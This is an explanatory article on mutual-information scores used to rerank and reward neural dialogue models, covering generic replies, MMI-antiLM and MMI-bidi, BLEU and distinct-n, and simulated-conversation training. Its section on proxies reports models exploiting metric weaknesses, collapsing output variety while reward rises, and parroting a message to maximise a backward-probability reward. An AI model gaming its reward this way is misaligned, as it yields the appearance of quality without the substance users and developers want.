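# Mutual-information rewards for dialogue agents

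## Why dialogue models give generic replies, and what mutual information measures

A mutual-information reward is a score for the replies of a dialogue agent, a program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. A reply scores high when it is much more likely after the message it answers than in conversation generally, and low when it would fit almost any message. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) proposed the score in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* because neural dialogue models at the time answered a large share of messages with "I don't know" or something close to it. Speech-recognition researchers were already using mutual information to fit their models in 1986.

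Dialogue researchers have since used the score in two ways. Some use it for reranking, where the model writes several candidate replies and the system sends the one with the best score, without changing the model. Others use it as a reward in reinforcement learning, which does change the model. Both methods are used mainly for open-ended conversation, which lacks the clear measure of success that a booking system has. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) treats this as the central difficulty in reward design.

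### How likelihood training leads to "I don't know"

The dialogue models of 2015 were sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that read one string of words and write another. They had first proved themselves in machine translation, with a sentence in one language as input and its translation as output. For dialogue, researchers put a message (S, for source) in place of the first and a reply (T, for target) in place of the second. The Stanford dissertation *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) describes the standard recipe. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the message into a vector of numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the reply word by word, and at each step gives every word in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the message and on the words already written. The product of these is the probability of the whole reply:

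p(T|S) = p(t₁|S) × p(t₂|S, t₁) × p(t₃|S, t₁, t₂) × …

A forward model is a network that computes p(T|S). Its training data are pairs of messages and replies, often millions of them. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise −log p(T|S) summed over the pairs, which makes the replies people gave as probable as the network can make them.

In use, a dialogue system usually outputs the most likely reply. No computer can score every possible string of words, so engineers approximate with beam search. The program keeps the K best partial replies, extends each with its K most likely next words, keeps the best K of the results, and repeats until the replies are complete.

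Li and colleagues trained such a model on 20 million pairs from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles, and listed its ranked candidate replies to a few simple questions. For "what is your name?" the top candidate was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.91 (closer to zero is more likely). "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir" came next at −0.92, then "Oh, my god!" at −0.97. Sensible answers ranked much lower than these evasive ones, with "My name is Robert" at −1.55 and "My name is John" at −1.58.

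Dialogue models give generic replies partly because the probability of a specific reply is divided among many alternatives. Suppose nine people in ten answered a question with a name, spread evenly over a hundred names, and one in ten said "I don't know". "I don't know" would have a probability of 0.1 and each name 0.009, so a rule that picks the most likely reply would choose "I don't know", even though only one person in ten says it. *Teaching Machines to Converse* makes the same point more generally, saying that dull replies resemble one another while interesting replies differ in many ways, which spreads their probability thinly.

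In Li and colleagues' OpenSubtitles training data, "I don't know" occurred in 0.45% of sentences. Four stock replies ("Oh my god", "I don't think that is a good idea", "I don't know" and "I don't know what you are talking about") made up 32% of everything their baseline model generated. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts a phrase and the other counts four replies, but the gap is too wide for the model to have been merely matching how often such lines occur in the subtitles.

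### Rival explanations

Li and colleagues attributed generic replies to the objective, p(T|S), which measures how likely the reply T is given the message S, but not how likely the message is given the reply. A reply that is probable after any message therefore always scores well. Other researchers blamed the search procedure, the data or the network, and each diagnosis suggests a different repair.

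Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015) gave early evidence that search contributes to generic replies. In *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, they found that most of the replies their model produced by beam search were generic. When they instead drew replies at random according to the model's own probabilities, the replies contained many topic-specific words and often kept to the subject. They reported this contrast without counts. Because the same trained network produced both sets of replies, likelihood training had not erased the specific ones, and they were hidden by the rule of choosing the single most probable reply.

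Li and colleagues considered sampling as a remedy for generic replies but rejected it, arguing that one should find a proper objective and optimise it exactly rather than add noise to an inadequate one. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, also note that models that rely on sampling are more likely to produce ungrammatical or irrelevant replies.

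A second explanation is the one-to-many problem in dialogue data. A question such as "What are you going to do?" has many good answers with different meanings, whereas a sentence has only a few good translations, all with the same meaning. *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (2018) argues that conditional likelihood is therefore a good objective for translation, where the two sides are equivalent, but a poor one for conversation.

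Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, ran a controlled test of whether loose pairing between inputs and outputs causes dull output. They took a working English-to-German translation system and shuffled increasing shares of the German sentences in its training data, so that these no longer matched their English partners. If loose pairing is the cause, the translator's output should become dull, like a chatbot's. The table gives the length of the output as a share of the human reference, the average rarity of its words (higher means rarer) and the entropy of its vocabulary, which rises as the output spreads over more words.

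| System | Length, % of reference | Word rarity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 81.3 | 8.08 | 7.92 |
| Translation, no shuffling | 98.9 | 11.1 | 9.98 |
| Translation, 25% shuffled | 97.9 | 10.9 | 9.81 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 96.6 | 10.8 | 9.66 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 92.6 | 10.6 | 9.39 |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 74.0 | 9.34 | 4.46 |

All three measures fell at every step, as the explanation predicts, but they fell slowly. With three quarters of the pairs shuffled, the translator's output was still closer to full length than the dialogue model's. It fell below the dialogue model's only when all the pairs were shuffled, which leaves the input with no bearing on the output. Shuffling also pairs inputs with wrong outputs, which is different from giving an input several right ones. And the dialogue model had learned from 221,000 examples, compared with the translator's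 5.8 million, so scarcity of data, one of the possible causes Serban and colleagues had listed, may account for part of its dullness. Wei and colleagues claim only that loose pairing could be one cause, which seems about right.

Many different messages can also receive the same reply. Csaky and colleagues measured variation in both directions by entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. A message has high entropy if many different replies follow it in the data ("What did you do today?") and low entropy if few do ("What color is the sky?"). A reply has high entropy if it follows many different messages, as "I don't know" does. In DailyDialog, a set of 13,000 everyday conversations, 60,000 of the 72,000 distinct messages appeared with only one reply, so the problem is confined to a small part of the data. Csaky and colleagues deleted the pairs with high-entropy messages, high-entropy replies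 or both (between about 6% and 12% of the pairs when they counted exact repetitions) and trained models on the rest. These models gave more varied replies by automatic measures, but the team left extensive human evaluation for later.

The third possible cause is frequency, which is hard to separate from the second because common utterances also have high entropy. In *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018) tried to derive the effect from the training loss, which they split into one part for choosing the words of the reply and another for ordering them. When choosing words, the more valid replies a message has, the less probability the model can give to any of them, so its best strategy is to favour words that many of the replies share. After "I would add Metropolis to the list", for example, some people praise the film, others talk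 about its director, and others ask whether it comes from a book. These replies share mostly filler words. They found that word order depends on grammar and very little on the message. The derivation treats the words of a reply as independent of one another and assumes an idealised frequency curve for the vocabulary, so it suggests a mechanism but doesn't prove it.

An intervention gives the same idea firmer support. *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss* (Jiang and Monz, 2019) found that the usual training loss favours frequent words. When the loss weighted words by frequency to counteract this, replies became more varied in both automatic and human evaluation.

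Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, reviewed explanations that blame the objective or the network: too little randomness in the model, an improper objective (Li's diagnosis) and too weak a signal from the message. They added a fourth, over-confidence. In their plots, the model's highest word probability tended to rise as the reply went on, so that an early bland word made the next bland word more certain. They offered this as a hypothesis and noted that nobody had yet published a test of a remedy based on it.

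These accounts can all be true at once. Scattered data give each specific reply a small probability, frequent words raise the probability of generic ones, and the search for a single best reply then picks generic replies almost every time, even when their lead is modest. Mutual information changes how the best reply is chosen but leaves the data alone. According to the 2018 survey, it therefore removes the incentive to be bland except where the training data contain that bias. The explanations are different for the large language models of 2026. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that traces their sameness to training on human preferences, and *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) cites findings that such post-training improves problem solving while making outputs more alike.

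### Pointwise mutual information and its two forms

The pointwise mutual information of a message and a reply compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

log [ p(S,T) / (p(S) p(T)) ] = log p(T|S) − log p(T)

Here p(T) is the probability of the reply regardless of what came before it. The difference is positive if the message makes the reply more likely, negative if it makes the reply less likely, and zero if it doesn't change the reply's probability. Its average over all message-reply pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is the mutual information between messages and replies, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Choosing the reply with the highest score is called maximum mutual information, or MMI.

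Li and colleagues put a weight λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, on the second term:

score = log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

At λ = 0, the score is plain likelihood. As λ rises, it penalizes common replies more heavily. Computing it requires the forward model and a second network, a language model that estimates p(T) without seeing the message.

Bayes' rule, which turns a probability of the reply given the message into one of the message given the reply, leads to the other form. It states that p(T) = p(T|S) p(S) / p(S|T), or in logarithms:

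log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T)

Putting this into the score and collecting terms gives

score = (1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) − λ log p(S)

The last term depends on the message alone. It is the same for every candidate reply to that message, so it cannot alter their order, and Li and colleagues drop it:

score = (1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

A backward model estimates p(S|T), the probability that message S prompted reply T. It has the same architecture as the forward model and is trained on the same pairs, with message and reply swapped. The reply "I don't know" gets a low backward probability because it could answer almost any question, whereas "Twenty-five" fits only a few.

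In the second form, the forward term rewards replies that a person might plausibly give, the backward term rewards replies that identify the message, and λ sets the trade-off between them. At λ = 1 the forward term vanishes, leaving only log p(S|T), so the score no longer rewards plausibility. This is harder to see in the first form because log p(T|S) stays in the formula, but the algebra is the same. At λ = 1 the subtraction leaves only the ratio of the two probabilities, which can be high even for a one-in-a-million reply.

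The two forms agree in theory, but they can rank the same candidates differently in practice because p(T|S), p(T) and p(S|T) come from three separately trained networks, whose estimates need not satisfy Bayes' rule.

### A worked example

Imagine a world with four messages, all equally likely, one of which is "What is your name?". "I don't know" has a probability of 0.4 after each of the four. "My name is John" has a probability of 0.2 after the question about the name and 1/60 after each of the other three. (Other replies share what is left.)

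The overall probability of "I don't know" is 0.4, because it is equally likely after every message. The overall probability of "My name is John" is the average of 0.2 for one message and 1/60 for each of the other three, or 0.0625. The backward probabilities follow from Bayes' rule, where each message has a probability of 0.25.

| | "I don't know" | "My name is John" |
|---|---|---|
| Forward probability after "What is your name?" | 0.4 | 0.2 |
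| General probability | 0.4 | 0.0625 |
| Backward probability of "What is your name?" | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Pointwise mutual information (natural log) | 0 | 1.16 |
| Score at λ = 0 | −0.92 | −1.61 |
| Score at λ = 0.5 | −1.15 | −0.92 |
| Score at λ = 1 | −1.39 | −0.22 |

The forward model gives "I don't know" twice the probability of "My name is John". Given "I don't know", the backward model assigns each of the four messages a probability of 0.25, the same as before the reply. Given "My name is John", it assigns the correct message a probability of 0.8. The specific reply therefore scores log 2 lower on the forward term and log 3.2 higher on the backward term, so it wins when λ log 3.2 exceeds (1 − λ) log 2, which happens when λ is above about 0.37.

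After any of the other three messages, "My name is John" has a forward probability of 1/60 and a backward probability of 1/15. Both are lower than those of "I don't know", which therefore scores higher at every λ. The score ranks a generic reply below another reply only when the other is better suited to the message.

If we add a garbled string, "Name John name", with a probability of one in a million after "What is your name?" and zero after the rest, its backward probability is 1, because it could only have come from that question. At λ = 0.5 it scores −6.9, too low to be chosen. At λ = 1 it scores 0 and beats "My name is John". The garbled string wins only above λ = 0.98 in this example, but a real model can produce a vast number of odd strings. Most of them never appeared in the backward model's training data, so its probability estimates for them are unreliable.

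### From a score to a reward

Li's reranking experiments of 2015 used the score only to select. For the score to change the model, one needs a way of training on a number that arrives after the whole reply is written. Policy gradient is the standard method. The model samples a reply, the score gives it a reward r, and the update raises or lowers the probability of that reply in proportion to the reward. In the form that *Teaching Machines to Converse* gives, the direction of the update is the average of

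(r − b) × ∇ log p(T|S)

where ∇ log p(T|S) is the change in the network's weights that would make the sampled reply more probable, and b is a baseline, for instance the mean of the rewards so far.

In the example, at λ = 0.5, "I don't know" earns −1.15 and "My name is John" earns −0.92. Both rewards are negative, as logarithms of probabilities always are, so without a baseline the update would lower the probability of whichever reply the model sampled. With b = −1.03, halfway between the two rewards, "I don't know" loses probability and "My name is John" gains it. Subtracting b makes single updates less erratic. It does not bias the average update, because the probabilities of all replies must sum to one and a constant reward therefore contributes nothing to that average. For the same reason, the second form can leave out −λ log p(S), which is constant for a given message and cancels in training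 as it does in ranking.

### BLEU, distinct-n and proxies

Researchers can judge whether any of this helps by asking people, which is slow and expensive, or by computing a metric. Two metrics recur throughout this literature.

BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures how many short word sequences, usually of one to four words, the output shares with a reference written by a person, on a scale from 0 to 100. In dialogue the reference is the actual reply, so BLEU runs into the one-to-many problem. "Watching movies" shares no words with "having lunch", though both answer the question. Wei and colleagues' dialogue model scored 1.84, while their translation model, with the same architecture, scored 27.2. Serban and colleagues chose not to use such metrics on single-best replies because they expected the scores to reflect matching pronouns and punctuation more than content.

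Researchers continued to disagree about how useful BLEU is for evaluating dialogue. Liu and colleagues argued in 2016 that it correlates poorly with human judgement. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* responds that they tested it on single sentences, which it was not designed for, and cites a study in which the correlation rose from 0.1 on single replies to nearly 0.5 on sets of 100. If that is right, BLEU can help compare two systems over a large test set, but it would be close to noise as a reward for individual replies.

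Distinct-n measures how varied a model's replies are. Li and colleagues count the different words (distinct-1) or two-word sequences (distinct-2) in everything a model generated and divide by the total number of words. A model that answers three messages with "I don't know" has produced nine words, three of them different, for a distinct-1 of 0.33. For distinct-2, some later authors divide by the total number of two-word sequences instead, which changes the values. Csaky and colleagues warn that the ratio falls as the test set grows, even for text written by people, because new words become rarer while the word count keeps rising. Scores from different test sets are therefore not comparable. Distinct-n also doesn't measure whether replies make sense, so a list of random words would score very well.

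BLEU, distinct-n and the mutual-information score are all proxies, numbers we can compute in place of a quality people want but can't write as a formula. A proxy can be good enough for measuring and still fail as a training target. The 2018 survey warns that when developers train a system directly on an automatic metric, the system may exploit the metric's weaknesses without the developers noticing. It considers BLEU fairly resistant because it has almost no parameters to exploit, and learned metrics more exposed because they have thousands or millions. A backward model is a neural network, so it belongs to the more exposed group.

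The danger remains in newer models. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on language models in which the variety of outputs collapses while the reward rises and each output looks good on its own, because the usual training measurements do not include variety. A mutual-information reward instead favours replies that make the original message easy to identify, whether or not they are worth reading. The simplest such reply is parroting, which repeats the message back and so identifies it almost perfectly.

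## Choosing among candidate replies by mutual information (2015)

Li and colleagues trained their networks by standard maximum likelihood and used mutual information only when choosing a reply, for two reasons. First, speech-recognition researchers had long trained models on the mutual-information criterion, but Li and colleagues called adapting it to sequence-to-sequence networks "empirically nontrivial". Second, they wanted to try different values of the weight λ. Training a network on the whole score fixes λ, so each new value requires another training run. Their hardware processed 600 to 1,200 words a second. At 1,000 words a second, a single pass through 23 million conversations of, say, 30 words each takes about eight days. With separately trained networks, λ appears only in the ranking formula, so it can be changed without retraining.

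They built one system on each form of the score. MMI-antiLM subtracts a language model, and MMI-bidi (for "bidirectional") adds a backward model.

### MMI-antiLM

MMI-antiLM starts from log p(T|S) − λ log p(T). Both probabilities are products over the words of the reply, so a program can compute the score as it writes. Each new word t adds

log p(t | S, earlier words) − λ log p(t | earlier words)

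and beam search can use this sum in place of plain likelihood.

A language model gives a high probability to any fluent text, generic or not, so subtracting that probability also penalises fluency. In theory, a λ below 1 should prevent this, because the forward model should penalise an ungrammatical string more than the subtraction rewards it. But Li and colleagues found that the search tended to pick ungrammatical replies that the forward model had not penalised enough.

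Some invented numbers show how this can happen. At λ = 0.5, a fluent word with a probability of 0.9 under both networks adds −0.05 to the score. A misplaced word with a probability of 0.01 under the forward model and 0.00001 under the language model adds 1.15. The misplaced word scores higher, even though it is 90 times less likely than the fluent word under the forward model, because its probability under the language model is 1,000 times lower than under the forward model. A search over thousands of strings will find such cases.

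Li and colleagues remedied this by applying the penalty only to the first few words. They replaced p(T) with U(T), which includes the language model's probabilities only up to a cut-off. The opening words largely determine the rest of a reply, so penalizing them does the most to steer the model away from "I don't know". Later in the reply, the network depends more on the words already generated and less on the message, and the ungrammatical stretches tended to appear there, especially in long sentences. A penalty that faded gradually worked no better than a sharp cut-off.

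They also added a term for length. Every extra word adds another negative log-probability, so likelihood alone favours short replies. The final score was

log p(T|S) − λ log U(T) + (length weight) × (number of words)

This is quite different from the mutual information of the whole reply. Two candidates with the same opening are ranked only by likelihood and length, however generic their endings are.

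### MMI-bidi

MMI-bidi uses the other form, (1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T). The backward model can compute p(S|T) only for a complete reply, so the score cannot guide the search word by word, and there are too many possible replies to score them all. Li and colleagues therefore generated candidates with the forward model and used the backward model only to rerank them.

The forward model runs a beam search with a beam of 200. At each step, the program moves finished replies to a list and continues with the best 200 unfinished ones, up to 20 words. Because replies end at different steps, the list grows longer than the beam. A beam of 20 produced 173 candidates on average.

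The backward model then scores each candidate. The program adds up the forward log-probability, the weighted backward log-probability and the length term, and sends the reply with the highest total. Li and colleagues set the weights with minimum error rate training, a procedure from machine translation that searches for the weights that give the best BLEU score on a development set. They say that tuning for BLEU tends to weight the two models about equally.

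The forward model generates candidates that are generally grammatical, so the backward model can rarely reward a garbled string.

### Results on tweets and film dialogue

The Twitter models learned from 23 million exchanges from the summer of 2012. Their input was the message and the turn before it. Sordoni and colleagues had assembled the test set of 2,114 exchanges for *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses* (2015). They also searched Twitter for other suitable replies to each message and had people check them, which provided an average of 3.58 reference replies per message for computing BLEU.

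Li and colleagues trained the other models on OpenSubtitles, whose files do not mark who is speaking. They treated each subtitle line as a turn and the next line as its reply, which is often wrong. For testing, they used 2,000 pairs from a database of film scripts that names the speakers, each with one reference reply.

| Test set | System | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Likelihood, beam search (baseline) | 4.31 | .023 | .107 |
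| Twitter | Likelihood, greedy search | 4.51 | .032 | .148 |
| Twitter | MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | .033 | .175 |
| Twitter | MMI-bidi | 5.22 | .051 | .270 |
| Twitter | Phrase-based translation | 3.60 | .098 | .351 |
| Twitter | Phrase-based translation, neural reranking | 4.44 | .101 | .358 |
| Film scripts | Likelihood, beam search (baseline) | 1.28 | .0056 | .0136 |
| Film scripts | MMI-antiLM | 1.74 | .0184 | .066 |
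| Film scripts | MMI-bidi | 1.44 | .0103 | .0303 |

(Greedy search takes the single most likely word at each step. The phrase-based systems are an older kind of translation software that builds a reply from stock phrases, and they learned from about 50 million examples.)

On Twitter, MMI-bidi raised BLEU by 21% over the baseline and distinct-2 to two and a half times the baseline. The phrase-based systems' output was even more varied, but their BLEU was lower than MMI-bidi's, and people in the human test liked their replies less.

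On the film scripts, the order of the two methods was reversed. MMI-antiLM raised BLEU by 36%, while MMI-bidi raised it by 12.5%, from 1.28 to 1.44. In the published conference version, Li and colleagues give the MMI-bidi gain as "+28.2%", which does not match their own scores and makes the two methods look closer than they were.

They attribute the reversal to the forward model trained on subtitles, which was so conservative that its candidate lists contained few replies worth choosing. MMI-antiLM changes the search, so it can reach replies that a likelihood search would drop after the second word. The scores fit this explanation, but they are BLEU values below 2, computed against a single reference and reported without confidence intervals.

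In the samples Li and colleagues drew at random, the MMI models' replies are more specific than the baseline's but do not always make sense. For the film line "How much time do you have here?", the baseline produced "I don't know" and MMI-antiLM produced "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." For "This has nothing to do with him", MMI-antiLM produced "I know him as much", which is barely grammatical. When someone on Twitter asked how long it takes to learn a drill, the baseline produced "I don't even know" and MMI-bidi produced "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which mentions time but does not answer the question.

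### How far to trust the BLEU gains

The Twitter test set favours specific replies. Sordoni and colleagues had three people rate each of about 33,000 exchanges, kept only the 4,232 with an average rating of at least 4 out of 5, and divided these between a development set and the test set. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relevance and interest played a part in this selection, which tends to exclude dull replies. In an unfiltered sample, some of the human replies would themselves have been dull, and the baseline would probably have matched them more often.

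The film-script test set was not filtered for interest, and both methods gained there too, so the selection of the Twitter data cannot be the whole explanation. But both lines in each film pair had to be between 6 and 18 words long, which excludes "I don't know" as a reference reply.

The MMI systems' weights, including one for reply length, were tuned to maximise BLEU. No system in the comparison adds only the length term to the baseline, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from mutual information and how much from replies of a better length.

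The dispute over BLEU also applies to these gains. Li and colleagues justify using the metric by citing *ΔBLEU* (Galley, Brockett and colleagues, 2015) as evidence that it correlates reasonably well with human judgement. But that paper's abstract claims the correlation for its own metric, a version of BLEU that weights each reference by human ratings of its quality. It reports that this version outperforms ordinary BLEU. In the single-reply test in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu and colleagues, 2016), the usual four-word version of ordinary BLEU had a rank correlation with human ratings of about 0.34 on Twitter and 0.12 on technical-support chats, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero.

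Sordoni and colleagues had more encouraging results with whole test sets, where BLEU scores ranked their systems in the same order as human judgments did. The 2015 results only partly fit this pattern. The reranked phrase-based system has a slightly higher BLEU score (4.44) than the neural baseline (4.31), but human judges preferred MMI-bidi to the phrase-based system by a much wider margin than they preferred it to the baseline, which suggests that they favored the baseline over the phrase-based system.

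### The human evaluation

For the main human test, Li and colleagues drew 1,000 items at random from the Twitter test set. For each item, five crowd workers compared a reply from MMI-bidi with one from a rival system and either chose the better reply or declared a tie. Identical replies automatically received equal scores. The gain is the average difference between the two systems' scores.

| MMI-bidi compared with | Gain | 95% interval |
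|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam search (baseline) | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| Likelihood, greedy search | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Phrase-based translation | 0.29 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Phrase-based translation, neural reranking | 0.28 | 0.25 to 0.32 |

Sordoni and colleagues had calculated such gains in an earlier test by giving each side 0.5 for identical replies. If the scale here was the same, a gain of 0.11 means that judges preferred MMI-bidi's reply 11 percentage points more often than the baseline's, for example in 50% of cases against 39%, with 11% ties. The difference is real but modest, and switching the baseline to greedy search was enough to reduce it to 0.08.

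The judges' instructions make even this result hard to interpret. Li and colleagues told them to prefer replies that were more specific to the message and the preceding turn over more generic ones, so a judge who thought "I don't know" was the better answer to a particular question was still supposed to mark it down. Specificity is close to what the score measures, so the test shows that MMI-bidi's replies are recognisably more specific, but it is weaker evidence that people would rather receive them.

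The earlier test gives a rough idea of how much the instructions may matter. When Sordoni and colleagues asked only "Which is better?", replies written by people beat a phrase-based system by 13.6 percentage points. MMI-bidi's margin over the phrase-based systems was about twice as large. A 2015 network is unlikely to have written better tweets than people did, so either the instructions widened the margins or the two tests used different scales.

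A separate rating avoided the problem by not mentioning specificity. On different days, seven judges per item rated the overall quality of MMI-bidi's replies to the same 1,000 messages on a five-point scale. The mean was 3.84, and the middle half of the ratings lay between 3.57 and 4.14. But Li and colleagues collected these ratings only for MMI-bidi. Without a baseline score for comparison, the mean indicates that the replies were acceptable, but not whether mutual information made them better.

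*The MSR-NLP System at Dialog System Technology Challenges 6*, by Galley, Brockett and colleagues, describes a later contest entry by four of the five 2015 authors, in which both MMI-bidi and a plain model received human ratings. The task was to write the final reply in customer-support conversations on Twitter. In the organisers' evaluation, the plain model with greedy search received an average rating of 3.31, and four versions of MMI-bidi received between 3.45 and 3.54. These ratings are better evidence of a gain in quality than the 2015 comparison, though the gain is again modest.

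The contest also gave the team doubts about where the method is appropriate. Support staff often ask customers to send a direct message, or "DM", because the details are private. "DM" appeared in 20.8% of the real replies, 63.6% of the organisers' baseline replies and 37.4% of replies from the MMI-bidi version tuned for BLEU, so the score removed much of the excess. But Galley and colleagues note that a bland reply is often appropriate in customer service, and that a company would be very unlikely to send some of their system's more adventurous replies ("another unhappy customer. thanks for sharing").

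### The dependence on the candidate list

MMI-bidi can only choose among the replies the forward model has listed. Li and colleagues call this an important limitation because the method needs a list that is already varied and informative, and training a model on likelihood does not encourage it to produce one.

A longer candidate list helps surprisingly little. On Twitter, Li and colleagues report BLEU scores of 5.76, 5.86 and 5.90 for beams of 20, 50 and 200, so a tenfold increase in the beam added only 0.14 points. (Their main results give 5.22 for the beam of 200, a discrepancy they do not explain.) *Teaching Machines to Converse* offers a reason, calling the assumption that the list is varied "far from valid" because the candidates often differ only in punctuation or small changes to a word. *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes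 the same problem in translation, where the lists for one test averaged 2,500 candidates per sentence.

*A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (2016) measured how much the candidate list matters by changing the search and keeping the reranking. For one film line, about a clan chief's duty to act, standard beam search had returned many candidates that began "If you want to fight, you must go to the" and ended with the temple, the police station or the palace. The new search ranks the continuations of each partial reply and subtracts a penalty from their scores that grows with the rank. For example, if the beam holds "he" and "it", and their top continuations are "he is" and "it is", then "it is" can displace the second-ranked "he has" even when "he has" is more probable. The beam then keeps continuations of more than one partial reply.

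| BLEU on OpenSubtitles | All replies | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search, no reranking | 1.30 | 1.59 | 0.89 |
| Diverse search, no reranking | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.06 |
| Standard search, reranking | 1.88 | 2.52 | 1.17 |
| Diverse search, reranking | 2.21 | 2.75 | 1.68 |

(Short replies are those whose reference has at most 6 words, and long ones those with more than 16. The reranking combines forward and backward probabilities with length and a language model.)

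Diverse search raised BLEU by 9% without reranking and 17% with it. On long replies, the gain with reranking was 44%. These results are consistent with standard search having given the reranker too few alternatives, especially where there are many ways to continue. A version that learned a separate penalty for each message reached a BLEU of 2.32 over all replies. Judges preferred its replies in 62% of comparisons and those of standard search in 16%, though these judges too had been told to prefer specific replies.

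However, replies can be worded differently and still mean the same thing. Li and colleagues had tried selecting candidates for low vocabulary overlap, but this produced pairs such as "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue" and did not improve performance. A reranker given only those two will return a generic reply whatever the value of λ.

Researchers kept reranking this way for years, and *Non-Autoregressive Neural Dialogue Generation* (2020) used it as a baseline with a beam of 10. One variant of the baseline added the diverse search, and another used a network that estimates a reply's final backward probability before the reply is complete. Both variants improve the search but don't change the forward model, so a good reply to which the model assigns a very low probability may still never reach the list. Training the forward model on the score could make such replies likely enough to be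 found.

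## The score as a reward in simulated conversations (2016)

A year after the reranking experiments, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) used the mutual-information score to train a dialogue model. Three of the six researchers had worked on the reranker. The model first learns to produce replies with a high mutual-information score. Two copies of it then converse with each other and learn from a reward that combines this score with two other scores.

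The team added simulated conversations to fix a problem that appears only over several turns. They had two copies of the 2015 reranker talk to each other, starting from "Where are you going?". One copy replied "I'm going to the restroom", the other replied "See you later", and every turn after that was "See you later". Each reply makes sense after the one before, and a mutual-information score is unlikely to penalise it, because one farewell is good evidence of another. To discourage such a reply, the training has to account for the turns that follow it.

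### Stage one: training on the mutual-information score

Li and colleagues began with ordinary likelihood training on about 80 million message-reply pairs from OpenSubtitles, with the two preceding turns as input. They then trained the model on mutual information before starting the simulated conversations, so that the conversations would contain more varied replies. Policy gradient can only reward replies that the model samples, and a model that mostly produces "I don't know" samples few others.

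In this stage, the model samples a list of candidate replies to each message. The original forward model and a backward model then compute each complete candidate's mutual-information score, which serves as the policy-gradient reward. A reply that is improbable under the original forward model therefore keeps its low forward score, even if the trained model gives it a high probability.

A single score for a whole reply does not show how much each word contributed to it, so Li and colleagues introduced the reward gradually. In a reply of T words, the model learns the first L by likelihood and the remaining T − L by policy gradient. For example, if L is 3 and the reply in the data is "My name is John", the model learns only the fourth word from the reward. L then shrinks to zero, so that the model learns the whole reply from the reward.

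The update subtracts a baseline from the reward, and another network computes this baseline from both the message and the generated reply. This is an odd choice because a baseline is certain to leave the average update unbiased only if it does not depend on the sampled reply. Also, if the network predicted every score perfectly, subtracting the baseline would leave no reward.

The reward at this stage includes the forward probability, which gives some protection against parroting. *DialoGPT* (2019) describes training that rewarded only the backward probability and collapsed into parroting.

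### Stage two: two copies in conversation

Each simulated conversation starts from a line in the subtitle data. Two copies of the model then take turns replying, with only the last two turns as input. Li and colleagues started with conversations of two turns and gradually lengthened them to five. They generated five candidates at every turn. If each candidate gets five continuations of its own, a five-turn conversation can take 5⁵, or 3,125, different courses. They give this growth as their reason for stopping at five turns.

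They also selected the opening lines, keeping the 0.8 million of 10 million messages that were least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". This removed openings such as "Why?", which give a conversation nothing to build on, but it also meant the simulations started where dull replies were least likely.

Every turn earns a reward, and the direction of the update is

(sum of the rewards of all turns) × (sum over all turns of ∇ log p(turn | two preceding turns))

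The formula thus credits each turn with the reward of the whole conversation. A "See you later" that starts a loop becomes less likely because the turns after it earn low rewards. The credit also includes rewards from earlier turns, which the turn cannot have influenced, and this makes the updates noisier.

### The three parts of the reward

The reward for a turn is a weighted sum:

0.25 × ease of answering + 0.25 × information flow + 0.5 × semantic coherence

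Ease of answering measures how unlikely a turn is to receive a dull reply. Li and colleagues wrote a list of eight dull replies that dialogue models often produce, including "I have no idea". The original forward model supplies the probability of each one as a reply to the turn, and the score is

−(average over the eight dull replies of log p(dull reply | turn) / words in the dull reply)

They expected the effect to extend to dull replies that weren't on the list, because many of these lie close to the listed ones in the network's internal representation.

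Information flow penalises an agent for repeating itself. The encoder turns the agent's current turn and its previous one into vectors, and the score is the negative logarithm of the cosine of the angle between them. Two identical turns have a cosine of 1 and score 0. A cosine of 0.5 gives a score of 0.69, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 2.3.

Semantic coherence is the mutual-information part:

log p(turn | two preceding turns) / words in the turn + log p(preceding turn | turn) / words in the preceding turn

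Without the divisions by length, this would be twice the 2015 score at λ = 0.5. Dividing by length keeps the reward from favouring short replies. However, Bayes' rule links the score to mutual information only when the logarithms are undivided, so the reward is closely related to mutual information but no longer exactly equivalent to it.

The 2015 reranker used mutual information to make replies more specific. Li and colleagues added it to the conversation reward mainly to stop the model from earning high rewards with ungrammatical or incoherent text. The other two scores can reward such text, because an abrupt change of subject differs from the agent's last turn and may not invite any of the eight dull replies. The invented figures below, for two replies to "How old are you?", show how the coherence score helps.

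| | "I'm 16." | "Did the horses like Vienna?" |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of answering | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Information flow | 0.6 | 1.6 |
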